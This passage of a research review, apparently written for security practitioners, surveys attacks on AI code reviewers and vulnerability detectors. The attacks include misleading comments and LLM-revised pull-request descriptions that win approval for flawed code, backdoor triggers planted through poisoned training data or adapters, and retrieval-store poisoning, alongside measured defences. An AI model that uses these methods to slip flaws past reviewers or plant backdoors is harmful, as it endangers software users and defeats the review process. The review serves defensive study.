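| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 |
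| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 |

Thornton used McNemar's test, which uses only the samples whose result changed. If the comments have no effect, a changed result is equally likely to be a lost detection or a gained one. Sonar Pro lost five detections and gained two, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 45% of the time. The effect was not close to significant for any model.

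The attack success rate would make the same data look worse, because it counts lost detections and ignores gained ones. By that measure, the commercial models lost 1% to 7% of their detections when the comments were added, and the open models lost 14% to 23%. But the open models gained about as many detections as they lost, so most of their losses were probably ordinary variation between runs. A study that reports only an attack success rate needs a repeat run without the attack to rule this out.

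The test could have missed a small effect. Five losses and no gains would give a p-value of 6%, just above the usual 5% threshold, so the test might not have detected a true loss of five points in a single model. An average also hides individual successful attacks. In one Java program with a multi-step authorisation check, the misleading comments made three models miss the flaw.

Thornton also tried three more elaborate kinds of comment on the first 30 samples: invented review records, long accurate notes on harmless parts of the code, and false arguments that cited real standards. They worked no better than the simple comments. Detection appeared to rise, but the 30 samples included no Java and were easier to begin with. Without any comments, the models caught 98.0% of the flaws in these samples, compared with 90.5% in the other 70.

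### Flaws that reviewers miss anyway

The models Thornton tested missed some flaws even when the code had no comments. Three of the five commercial models missed a race condition, in which something changes after a program checks a permission but before it acts on it. Four missed a timing flaw, where the time a login check takes reveals information about a secret. Three missed an authorisation flaw in a Java program whose access rules were each correct but together left a gap. Each result comes from a single sample, so it doesn't show how often the models miss that type of flaw. Still, an attacker who can introduce such a flaw may not need a misleading comment to hide it.

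Models that review pull requests also catch some types of flaw more reliably than others. When Melo and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 for an ordinary code review without mentioning security, the models rejected the change because of the actual flaw in over 80% of SQL injection and code injection cases. For use-after-free, where a program keeps using memory it has already released, the rates were only 30% and 20%.

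Missing checks are especially hard to notice because the reviewer has to think of something that isn't there. In *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, CodeRabbit identified the real flaw in 13 of 17 pull requests where the flaw was visible in the code, but in only 3 of 14 where a required check was missing. Melo and colleagues cite research from 2021 showing that human reviewers find vulnerabilities harder to spot as a change spreads over more files.

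### Telling the model that the code is safe

Before attacking any pull requests, Alexopoulos and colleagues tested how easily a suggestion could influence six models. They took 250 pairs of vulnerable and repaired files from real projects, three of which lacked a usable vulnerable file. They asked about each file in five ways: neutrally, with a weak or strong suggestion that it contained a flaw, and with a weak or strong suggestion that it didn't. The table compares the neutral request with the strong claim that the file was safe:

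| Model | Vulnerable files flagged, neutral | Vulnerable files flagged, "safe" | Repaired files flagged, neutral | Repaired files flagged, "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 96.8% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 68.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 95.2% | 49.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 92.8% | 66.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 95.7% | 54.9% |
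| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 71.2% |

Detection fell by 16 to 93.5 percentage points in the first four models, which are older. It fell by 22 points in Sonnet 4.5 and by 7 in Opus 4.5, though the Opus 4.5 drop was not significant.

These drops overstate the damage, because most of the models flagged nearly every file under the neutral request, whether or not it had been repaired. The claim of safety reduced false alarms at least as much as detections. For Sonnet 4.5, the gap between the detection and false-alarm rates grew from about 2 percentage points to 21. Some of the alarms on repaired files pointed to other, real bugs, but 75% were false in a sample that Alexopoulos and colleagues checked by hand.

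They also checked whether the models had found the right flaw. Opus 4.5 named the actual vulnerability in 54% of its detections under the neutral request and in 61.5% when told that the code was safe. Multiplying by the detection rates gives about 52% of all vulnerable files under the neutral request and 55% under the claim of safety. The corresponding figures for Sonnet 4.5 are 41% and 44%. So the two newer models found the real flaw about as often under both prompts, and the detections they lost were mostly ones they had made for the wrong reason. GPT-4o-mini, however, lost nearly all its detections and correctly explained only 8 of 247 flaws when told that the code was safe.

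The experiment also put the claim in the reviewer's instructions, which an outside contributor can't edit. Shahriar and colleagues tested something closer to a real attack. They gave eight models functions from PrimeVul's test pairs, each with an invented pull request. The false details were a respected author, a remark about the benefits of avoiding false alarms, and a list of tools that had supposedly found no problem. The attacker wrote this text once and never saw a verdict. Together, the three details suppressed 75% to 97% of the detections made by five open-weight models, and 16% to 45% of those made by Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

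Here, too, many of the detections were weak evidence of a vulnerability. In a related experiment on the same functions, half of which were vulnerable, the models' precision stayed between 49% and 55% whatever the context, while guessing would give 50%. Across all models and types of context, recall and the false positive rate rose and fell almost exactly together. Shahriar and colleagues compare the effect to a volume knob, since the context makes a model more or less likely to raise an alarm but no better at telling vulnerable code from benign code.

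A merge gate would still let the flaw through if the model became less inclined to flag code. But the 97% measures how easily an attacker can stop a model from flagging code when it could barely tell good code from bad. The comparison also lacks a control with harmless metadata. The models first saw the functions with no metadata, so some verdicts may have changed just because the prompt was longer and looked like a routine pull request.

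### Descriptions revised after each rejection

Alexopoulos and colleagues then attacked copies of real review pipelines. They reintroduced 33 known flaws, 17 in projects that use Claude Code as a reviewer and 16 in projects that use CodeRabbit. When the changes had bland descriptions, Claude Code rejected 16 of 17 and CodeRabbit rejected 13 of 16.

Fixed templates didn't help the attacker. They contained general claims about the author's authority or the code's correctness, much like the comments in Thornton's experiment. Only one of the 264 combinations of template and flaw reversed a rejection, and CodeRabbit rejected that change in all five repeat reviews. Some templates backfired. Claude Code approved one change with a bland description but rejected it when the description claimed a security improvement that the code contradicted. In other cases it treated the author's credentials as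 a warning sign.

The second attack used a language model to write a description specifically for each change, arguing from the code and following the project's own conventions. The first version got 15 of the 33 changes approved. After each rejection, the attacker's model revised the text to answer the objections:

| | Claude Code | CodeRabbit |
|---|---|---|
| Approved with a bland description | 1 of 17 | 3 of 16 |
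| Approved with the first tailored description | 8 of 17 | 7 of 16 |
| Approved after up to ten revisions | 17 of 17 | 15 of 16 |
| Approvals that held in repeat reviews | 76% | 66% |

Claude Code needed at most four revisions. In one successful pull request, the description contained a false mathematical proof that nobody could bypass the authorisation rules, and the reviewer rated the change's security 10 out of 10. The only failure involved a flaw that let outsiders run text as code, where CodeRabbit objected to the dangerous function call every time, whatever the description said.

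The reviewer's objections gave the attacker useful information, so persistence alone doesn't explain these results. Alexopoulos and colleagues resubmitted each rejected change ten times with its bland description. Claude Code approved the changes in only 4% of these reviews, and CodeRabbit in 8%. They also took the 17 changes that had needed revision and wrote ten new descriptions for each without using the reviewer's feedback. At least one description succeeded for 7 of the 17 changes, but none of those approvals held in all five repeat reviews.

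An earlier version of the study, from March 2026, tested GitHub Copilot instead of CodeRabbit. Misleading descriptions succeeded in 12 of 34 single attempts (35%) against Copilot and in 15 of 17 cases (88%) against Claude Code when the attacker could revise.

No human maintainer read the pull requests, and Alexopoulos and colleagues expect a person would find them suspicious. The researchers also refused Claude Code's requests to run code, so it had to judge the arguments by reading. A reviewer that could run the old exploit might have rejected many of these changes.

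### Why the results differ

The age of the models doesn't explain the disagreement. Thornton and Shahriar and colleagues tested three of the same models, with very different results:

| Model | Share of detections lost, Thornton | Share of detections lost, Shahriar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17% | 97% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 45% |

Neither attacker revised the text, so adaptation can't explain this difference either. The code probably explains much of it, because a model has less need to rely on what the author says when the code contains clear evidence of a flaw. Thornton's programs were short and written for the test, and static analysis could detect every flaw in them. The PrimeVul functions come from real projects, and many can't be judged without the surrounding code.

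Shahriar and colleagues found some support for this in their data. When they changed only the supposed author of the code, recall moved by about 17 points for flaws that require reasoning about a program's state, such as use-after-free or division by zero, and by about 9 points for flaws with a recognisable pattern, such as an out-of-bounds write.

The results also depend on scoring. Thornton counted a detection if the model's answer contained a keyword for the right flaw, while Shahriar and colleagues counted any "vulnerable" label, which a model might give for the wrong reason and easily withdraw. Keyword scoring can also go wrong, because a misleading comment may name the flaw it denies, and a model that repeats the comment then appears to have detected the flaw. Thornton argues that scoring errors cancel out because the same keywords apply to both versions of the code, but this error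 can occur only in the version with comments. The effect is probably small, since an audit found one such case in 14 answers.

Alexopoulos and colleagues counted recommendations to merge, so they would record a successful attack if a reviewer mentioned the flaw as a minor concern but still recommended merging. Thornton would record a detection in the same case. A reviewer can also block a pull request without identifying its flaw. In *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, CodeRabbit blocked 24 of 31 harmful pull requests but identified the real flaw in only 16.

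Alexopoulos and colleagues' experiment provides the clearest comparison between fixed and adaptive attackers, because the code, the reviewers and the scoring stayed the same. Thornton's null result matches the failure of the fixed templates in that experiment, and doesn't contradict the success of text that the attacker tailored to one change and revised.

Where the text appears seems to matter less. When Alexopoulos and colleagues hid the description and commit message but left the comments, only one more change got through than with bland text. But the attacker had written all three to work together, so comments written to persuade on their own might do better. *ALIBI* reports success rates above 90% for adaptive comments against all four detectors tested, on flaws of a single type.

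Newer models appear harder to persuade. Melo and colleagues presented about 1,000 harmful changes with 15 fixed kinds of story, such as a claim that the change fixed a bug, was a routine clean-up or had already been approved. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5 rejected roughly 70% or more under every story, and weaker models rejected far fewer. The cases were difficult, because Melo and colleagues kept only changes that had fooled at least one of two small models. But all 15 stories were deceptive, so the rejection rates don't show how the models would have done with a neutral description.

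Adaptive text may also be becoming less effective. Gong and colleagues found that an attack that changed the code succeeded 2.5 times as often as the best text-only attack against Sonnet 5, and 12.5 times as often against GPT-5.5. Text-only attacks therefore succeeded in at most 40% of cases against Sonnet 5 and 8% against GPT-5.5.

### Defences against misleading text

The simplest defence is to hide the author's text from the reviewer. Alexopoulos and colleagues reran the 32 successful attacks with an empty description, and 16 still succeeded. When they also removed the commit message and comments, only four succeeded. The reviewers had approved the same four with bland text, so this redaction removed the whole effect of the misleading text. In the March version, redaction combined with instructions to ignore such text restored detection in 16 of 17 cases against Claude Code.

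Removing the description was not enough to protect CodeRabbit. In individual cases, an attack could still succeed through either the comments or the commit message. One attack exploited CodeRabbit's text search, which looked for the name of a protective function and found it in a comment, although the program never called the function there. A search that parses the structure of the code would have ignored the comment.

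Thornton recommends against removing comments because weaker models lose helpful context, but the evidence for this is thin. DeepSeek Chat's detection rate fell from 93% with misleading comments to 89% after their removal, the same as its rate on code that never had comments. By Thornton's own test, this difference could easily be chance. In the same experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 did slightly better without comments. Real comments and descriptions do help reviewers understand a change, though. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested redaction only on harmful changes, so we don't know how many good changes a reviewer would reject without this information.

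A project could instead leave the text in place and warn the model about it. In Thornton's experiment, an instruction to treat all comments as untrusted cut the newly missed flaws from 14 to 4. Requiring the model to follow a fixed procedure, tracing data from its source to its use, cut them only to 10. Shahriar and colleagues tried a general instruction to ignore the metadata, and a more specific warning that the person who submitted the code may also have written the text around it:

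| Model | Detections hidden, no defence | General instruction | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 88% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 | 97% | 87% | 69% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 93% | 83% | 49% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 89% | 87% | 68% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 75% | 64% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 27% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 18% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 21% | 25% |

The specific warning worked well for Gemini and GPT-5.2, but the attack hid more of Claude's detections when the warning was included. A project would have to test an instruction on its own reviewer, and again after changing models.

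Thornton's best defence was to give the model findings from static analysis and ask it to verify them. This raised detection from 92.5%, the rate with misleading comments and no defence, to 96.9%. Reviewing the code twice, with and without comments, and combining the results gave 96.1%. Scanning for suspicious comments and warning the model about them gave 95.1%, but recovered none of the flaws that the models had missed before.

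The 96.9% is probably too optimistic for real projects. Static analysis could detect every flaw in the test, so the tool could always give the model a useful hint. When the tool misses a flaw, the model gets no hint and may even take the lack of one as a sign that the code is safe. The samples also included no benign code, so the experiment can't show whether the hints caused more false alarms.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested what happens when the analysis is wrong. They gave 11 model configurations notes about functions from 916 PrimeVul pairs. Some notes were true, some falsely claimed that a missing check was present (false assurances), and others falsely claimed that an existing check was missing (false alarms). True notes improved accuracy by only about 2 points. False assurances lowered detection of real flaws by up to 19 points compared with true notes about the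 same operations, while false alarms never significantly reduced accuracy.

When a note falsely claimed that a check was missing, the models tended to look for the check and find it, but they often didn't look when a note falsely claimed that a check was present. Failing to look is the more dangerous mistake if the author is hostile, because an attacker wants to reassure the reviewer.

Liu and Gao also tried changing the instructions, but their best version failed when they retested it on new data. Checking each note against the code in a separate request worked better. The model then reviewed the function with the false notes marked as refuted, and its accuracy under false assurances rose by 12 points on 300 new pairs. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and not statistically significant.

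The same approach could apply to anything the author writes. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* treats comments, documentation and tests in a pull request as claims that the reviewer has to verify against the code. For `save_score`, if a comment said that callers check the index, the reviewer would search for every caller and accept the comment only if all of them check it.

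## Can the detector be corrupted before it is used?

Someone who can tamper with a detector's training data or weights can make it pass flawed code that carries a chosen mark, while it works normally on all other code. In one experiment, altering 109 of 21,854 training functions was enough to hide most marked flaws from a small detector. The experiments start with the altered samples already in the training set, and inserting them may be harder than the rest of the attack.

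### A trigger and a target

Tampering with a detector before it is used is called poisoning. The hidden behaviour this produces is a backdoor, and the mark that activates it is the trigger. *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi, 2020) defines a backdoor as a pair of operations. The trigger operation T turns a program *z* into T(*z*), which behaves the same but contains the trigger. The target operation *r* changes the correct label to the one the attacker wants. For a detector D, *r* changes 1 (vulnerable) to 0 (benign), and the success rate is the probability that D(T(*z*)) = 0 when *z* is vulnerable.

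To implant a backdoor, the attacker takes some vulnerable functions, adds the trigger, labels them benign and gets them into the training data. Suppose the trigger is a function name ending in `_zebra`. Every training function with such a name has a benign label, so the name is an easier clue to learn than the flaw. The finished detector would flag a vulnerable function named `save_score` but pass the same function if it were named `save_score_zebra`. The attacker doesn't have to search for an edit that the detector mishandles, as in ordinary evasion, because they chose the edit before training.

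Clean accuracy can't reveal a backdoor because the test set contains almost no triggers. If a share *q* of the test functions contains the trigger, the backdoor can change accuracy by at most *q*. A trigger found in 3 of 2,732 test functions could lower accuracy by at most about 0.1 percentage points, which is less than the usual difference between two training runs.

### From dead code to coding style

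Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi used dead code, which never runs, as the trigger. In some experiments they inserted the same line every time, and in others they generated varied lines from a small grammar, which worked almost as well. Dead code is hard to remove automatically. An industrial compiler on its highest optimisation setting failed to detect that a condition involving a sine could never be true. They tested models that summarise code, not vulnerability detectors.

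Li, Li and colleagues targeted detectors with CodePoisoner, an attack described in *Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models* (2022). In their example, a poisoned detector flags a function that uses an outdated encryption protocol, but passes it once someone adds an unused variable. With 2% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded 98.3% of the time on average across defect detection and two other tasks. AFRAIDOOR, a 2023 attack, picks new variable names to suit each function, so the poisoned samples share no fixed string.

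In *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) use a rare way of writing something ordinary, such as an unusual form of loop, as the trigger instead of adding code. They listed 25 such patterns, measured how common each was in a large public collection of code, and kept those found in fewer than 10% of programs. They preferred patterns that a model learned quickly in a short trial. Rarity matters because a common pattern also appears in flawed functions with correct labels. When a pattern appeared in 60% of the clean training data, the attack's average success fell below 50%.

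Ye and colleagues tested the attack on Devign, with CodeBERT as the detector. One percent of the training data is about 219 functions.

| Trigger | Success, 1% poisoned | Success, 5% poisoned | Success, 10% poisoned | Clean accuracy, 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra letters in names | 99.7% | 100% | 100% | 64.1% |
| Dead code | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 63.2% |
| AFRAIDOOR | 88.4% | 100% | 100% | 63.0% |
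| Rare coding style | 70.5% | 93.2% | 95.5% | 63.0% |

Accuracy without poisoning was 63.6%, so a team that checked only accuracy would not notice the poisoning. At 10% poisoning, the style trigger also succeeded 95.5% of the time on CodeT5 and 96.5% on the 3-billion-parameter StarCoder.

The results at 1% are less certain than they appear in the table. One rewritten loop's success rate ranged from 59% to 86% across the study's experiments. All these detectors were also weak to begin with. About 54% of Devign's functions have the same label, so a program that always predicted that label would be only about 9 points less accurate than CodeBERT.

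### Finding the poisoned samples

A team that suspects its training data can look for samples that the model represents in an unusual way. The best-known method, spectral signatures, comes from image classification, and Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi adapted it to code:

1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. For each sample *x*, record the model's internal representation R(*x*), a long list of numbers, and subtract the average R̄ over all samples.
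3. Find the direction *v* in which the results vary most.
4. Give each sample the score ((R(*x*) − R̄) · *v*)², which is high if the sample lies far out in that direction.
5. Remove the samples with the highest scores and train again.

This works if the trigger leaves a strong common trace in the representations. A single direction wasn't enough for code, so Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi used several.

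Samples poisoned with the rare-style trigger are much harder to detect than those with older triggers. Ye and colleagues tried spectral signatures and three other methods on training data with 10% poisoned samples, though they don't specify the task in their table. With CodeT5, the four methods found on average 52% to 66% of the poisoned samples for the three older triggers, but only 18% for rare styles, where they also wrongly flagged 9% of the clean samples. With StarCoder, they found 21% of the rare-style samples and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones. Two of the methods did worse than chance with StarCoder, flagging a larger share of the clean samples than of the poisoned ones.

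Suppose a team applies a method with the average CodeT5 rates to 21,854 training functions, of which 2,185 are poisoned. The method removes about 402 poisoned functions and 1,719 clean ones. The poisoned share falls from 10% to 9%, which is still far more than the attack needs.

People did somewhat better, though they could not check a whole training set this way. Ye and colleagues asked two groups of ten people with computer science backgrounds to pick out poisoned samples by majority vote. The groups found 92% and 100% of the dead-code samples, but only 42% and 50% of the rare-style ones. They also found 58% and 75% of AFRAIDOOR's samples, although people in an earlier test could recognise under 5%.

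How well spectral signatures work also depends on their settings. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) found this for models that summarise Python code. It tested 28 settings on each combination of three kinds of trigger and three poisoning rates. Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time. The paper did not test vulnerability detectors, so its numbers may not carry over to them.

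In five of the nine cases (the study counts six), another setting stopped more attacks than the usual one. When 5% of the data was poisoned with varied dead code, the attack still succeeded every time after cleaning with the usual setting, but only 4% of the time with the best one. Using ten or more directions worked well at 1% poisoning, while fewer directions tended to work slightly better at higher rates. A defender doesn't know the poisoning rate, so can't easily tell which setting to use.

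Le and colleagues also show that the share of poisoned samples removed correlates only weakly with how well a defence works (0.31, where 1 would mean identical rankings). The share of the remaining data that is clean correlates more strongly, at 0.76. But even when 99.9% of the remaining data was clean, in a test with the newer model Qwen2.5-Coder, a fixed trigger still worked every time.

A team can also rewrite all the training code in one style, which removes the trigger if they happen to standardise the right feature. Ye and colleagues tried this on a loop trigger that succeeded 89% of the time at 5% poisoning. Forcing every such loop into a different form cut success to 7%. Standardising an unrelated feature changed nothing, and standardising on the trigger's own form raised success to 99%. Using language models to rewrite the code disrupted 48% to 77% of the rare-style triggers, depending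 on the model, compared with at least 78% of the older ones.

An attacker may not need a trigger. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) reports that static analysis, spectral signatures, and another method based on internal representations all had significant limitations against poisoning without a trigger. That study concerns models that write code. The equivalent attack on a detector would train it to overlook one type of flaw, which the attacker would then exploit. Measuring recall separately for each type of flaw could expose this.

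### How many samples does it take?

Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, poisoned much less of Devign than earlier studies had. They also measured something that many studies leave out, namely how often an unpoisoned detector passes flawed code with the trigger in it. The table gives the share of such code that CodeBERT labelled benign:

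| Trigger | No poisoning | 21 functions, random | 21 functions, selected | 109 functions, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dead code | 56.7% | 60.6% | 70.7% | 92.9% |
| Varied dead code | 55.8% | 58.3% | 73.9% | 90.3% |
| Assertion that is always true | 50.8% | 57.4% | 61.1% | 98.3% |
| Renamed function | 63.4% | 89.2% | 92.8% | 99.4% |
| Rewritten constant | 58.1% | 53.8% | 61.3% | 84.5% |

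The unpoisoned detector already missed more than half of these flaws, so, as with evasion, the ones that matter are those it would otherwise have caught. For fixed dead code, it caught 43.3% without poisoning and 7.1% with 109 poisoned functions, a loss of more than four fifths. With 21 random ones, it still caught 39.4%.

Ye and colleagues seem to count successes differently. Their weakest triggers succeeded only 6% of the time at 1% poisoning, which would be surprising if the success rate included every flaw that such a weak detector misses. This makes the two sets of results hard to compare.

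For the "selected" column, Lee and colleagues chose which functions to poison by training a trial model and measuring how much the trigger changed its output on each one. This helped most when the attacker could poison very few functions, though results at that level varied a lot between runs. The selection also worked when the trial model and the victim model had different designs, with a loss of at most 3 points. Lee and colleagues didn't test any defences.

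These percentages may give the wrong idea of how attacks scale. *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* (2025) reports a working backdoor in a code summariser from 20 poisoned samples among 454,451 (0.004%), and concludes that the absolute number matters as well as the share. Mada's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a 2025 study of language models in general by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor and the number stayed roughly constant as the models grew. If that holds for detectors, collecting more clean data would offer little protection.

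More clean data may even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small image classifier on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the wrong label 7, along with correctly labelled pictures of other digits. When they added the patch to test pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier classified 9.8% of them as 7. The rate rose to 60.5% when the training data also included 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch.

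They explain this with a simple regression in which the predicted behaviour is *a* × task + *b* × trigger. In the poisoned samples the task and the trigger always occur together, so any weights with *a* + *b* = 1 fit equally well, and training tends to put most of the weight on the task. Clean samples contain the task without the trigger or the behaviour, so they push *a* towards 0. This leaves *b* close to 1, and the trigger then works on new inputs.

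The effect also appeared in language models, but only when the clean data resembled the poisoned data. Unrelated instructions didn't produce it. A vulnerability dataset would already contain similar clean data, since it includes many flawed functions with correct labels and no trigger. This is an inference, because Clarke and colleagues' examples come from other tasks. It suggests that a team shouldn't clear a suspicious batch just because a model trained on that batch alone behaves well.

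### Who could do it?

Ye and colleagues assume that attackers publish poisoned code in repositories and forums and inflate its popularity so that people collect it. This might work on a general code model, which learns from much of the public internet. But an outsider can't as easily add a hundred functions to a vulnerability dataset built from security fixes.

The benign label, however, is easy to get, since usually nobody checks the functions that a fix left unchanged. Someone who maintains a project with a genuine CVE could leave flawed functions next to the fixed one. Zhang and Chen's large recheck of labels wouldn't have found them, because it covered only functions labelled vulnerable. More simply, an attacker could publish an altered copy of a well-known dataset and hope that someone trains on it, though comparing the copy with the original would expose the changes.

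A downloaded model is probably the more realistic danger for a team that runs its own detector, because whoever uploads the model controls all of its training. Mada, of the security company AISLE, demonstrated this with adapters, small files of extra weights that change how a model behaves. He trained one for each of five open-weight models, using a single graphics processor for up to a few hours. With its adapter, each model fixed security flaws correctly but added a harmless marker line whenever the code came from the Linux kernel. The line appeared in all 613 kernel tests and none of the 328 others.

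AISLE sells a product that addresses this risk. The models in the demonstration repaired code instead of judging it. A detector that overlooked flaws in one project would be a close equivalent, but Mada didn't build one. The trigger in his test was the project itself, which the models recognised from file paths and coding style. An attacker using this kind of trigger wouldn't have to add anything to the code, so a reviewer would have no odd name or dead branch to notice.

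An attacker can also corrupt detectors that look up past flaws by changing what they retrieve, without any retraining. Researchers have tested this attack on models that write code. *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) adds vulnerable examples to a store of secure code, and *CodePoisonRAG* (2026) adds 85 poisoned snippets to 12,053 clean entries, or 0.7% of the total. A literature search found no comparable test on vulnerability detectors, so the size of the risk to them is unknown.

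Whether the detector can be corrupted before it is used probably depends on what its store contains and who can add to it. *MulVul* (2026) uses its labelled training set as the store, including a pool of functions labelled clean, so a flawed function falsely labelled clean could serve as evidence that similar code is safe. It would be harder to make Vul-RAG judge flawed code safe, because false entries would have to displace every past case that matches the flaw.

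The detector in *Detecting Vulnerability-Inducing Commits via Multi-Stage Reasoning with LLM-Based Agents* (2026) adds each commit it judges vulnerable to its store. An attacker could submit harmless code that it wrongly flags, and the stored commits might cause more false alarms. The system periodically deletes reports that turn out to be false, which limits the damage if someone identifies them in time. *VulTriage* (2026) builds its store from the public CWE list, which an outside contributor to the project under review can't edit.

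## What have real attackers done?

No public case confirms that anyone has planted a vulnerability and got it past a learned detector. Attackers have written text for AI scanners to read, but those were malware scanners, and most of the attempts failed or have no known result. The best-documented ways to get bad code accepted are to earn a maintainer's trust or to take over an account or system that already has it, and neither depends on fooling a model.

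### The sceptics' case

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that attackers seldom need the optimised attacks that researchers study. It assumes that attackers choose the easiest method that works, and points out that a deployed model is only one part of a larger system, so fooling the model may not be enough.

To test this, they searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model err). A security company also gave them about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that its detector had been unsure about. Most of the pages were unlike the training data. In a small subset of the rest, they found decades-old evasion techniques.

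Two other cases concern the effort an attack takes. Facebook's spam filter has several layers, and the first ones block large-scale attacks such as repeated queries. An attacker has to get past every layer and doesn't see a verdict immediately. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, but the third-placed team submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that query counts leave out much of the human effort. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that they reviewed, three gave a cost in dollars and none measured people's time.

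The phishing evidence is incomplete because the company supplied only pages that its detector was unsure about. A page that fooled the detector completely would have received a confident "benign" verdict and wouldn't have been in the sample. The incident database likewise contains only attacks that someone noticed and understood. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet prove their claim. But in May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* still cited a lack of concrete evidence that any real attacker had used gradients to evade network intrusion detection.

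Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, ask when a company should pay for a robust model, one that is hard to fool. Such models can cost 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train, and they usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Let *A* be the accuracy of the ordinary model, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy lost by making the model robust. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, that the robust model errs on attacks only as often as on other inputs, and that all errors cost the same. Leaving out training costs, the two models break even when

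*z* = *A* × *p*.

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using. With fewer attacks, the required accuracy is even closer to 95%.

The result changes greatly if a successful attack costs more than an ordinary error, as Raff and colleagues say it often does. Write *c*ₐ for the cost of an attack and *c*ₙ for the cost of an ordinary error. The break-even point becomes

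*z* = *A* *p* *c*ₐ / ((1 − *p*) *c*ₙ + *p* *c*ₐ).

Suppose one code change in 10,000 is an attack. If a successful attack does as much harm as an ordinary error, a robust detector could lose only about 0.01 percentage points of accuracy and still be worth using. If the attack does 1,000 times as much harm, the detector could lose 8.6 points. A planted flaw in a widely used library could easily do 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, so robustness can be worthwhile even when attacks are rare.

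For most companies, Raff and colleagues recommend ordinary controls instead: limiting who can query the model, adding hand-written rules, retraining often enough that a prepared attack goes out of date, and having people check a random sample of verdicts. Of the threats they consider, they judge only evasion by attackers with limited access to be realistic. They call white-box attacks impractical because anyone with that much access probably has easier options.

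Random checks and hand-written rules would also work for code review. Limiting queries is much less useful when an attacker can download the detector or copy a public project's review process. In one case from the same paper, researchers studied the antivirus product Cylance and extracted a list that it used to avoid false alarms. When they added strings from this list to malware, the product labelled it benign. Anyone could obtain the product and study it the same way, and Raff and colleagues consider a robust model one of the few viable solutions in such cases. A team that uses an open-weight detector is in a similar position.

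### When the clever attack is also the cheap one

Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, agree that real gradient attacks are very rare, but they found a system where such an attack was the easier option. Gmail used a small model called Magika to identify the type of an attached file and send it to a suitable malware scanner. Gmail ran the same Magika weights that Google had released publicly. Changing 13 bytes of a malware file made Magika misidentify it in 90% of cases, which could send it to the wrong scanner. The researchers had Gmail's permission and didn't target any users. Google has since deployed a defence, and a well-resourced attacker needed to change 50 bytes to beat it 20% of the time.

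A code-review system could have the same weakness if a fast model decides which changes get a thorough review. An attacker would only need to fool that model. Source code is harder to change than a malware file, though, because people may read it.

Language models have made a different kind of attack cheap. An attacker can write a misleading comment in minutes, without a surrogate model or gradients, and in the laboratory tests described earlier each revision cost less than $2. Other attackers can then copy the technique. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* reports that on 12 May 2026 a criminal group published the complete source code of a worm that spreads through software packages. Later variants of the worm include text aimed at AI scanners. This is consistent with the sceptics' premise that attackers prefer cheap methods, which implies that they would try plain text long before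 gradients.

### Linux patches and XZ Utils

Two cases from before AI review became common show how attackers can use a project's trust in its contributors. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent a handful of patches to Linux developers under false names. Each patch appeared to fix a small bug, but the researchers had designed it to introduce a more serious one.

Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, who ran the study, called these patches "hypocrite commits". They looked for places in Linux where a vulnerability was almost complete. For example, a patch presented as a fix for a memory leak can create a use-after-free by releasing memory that existing code still uses. The patch looks sensible to a reviewer, and the code that makes it dangerous may be in another function.

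Wu and Lu concluded that the method was feasible, and said they had warned the maintainers before anyone could merge the flawed patches. But the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board reported in May 2021 that kernel developers had caught or ignored every invalid patch. Developers also rechecked 435 earlier commits from the university and found 39 that had passed review but still needed fixing, apparently because of honest mistakes.

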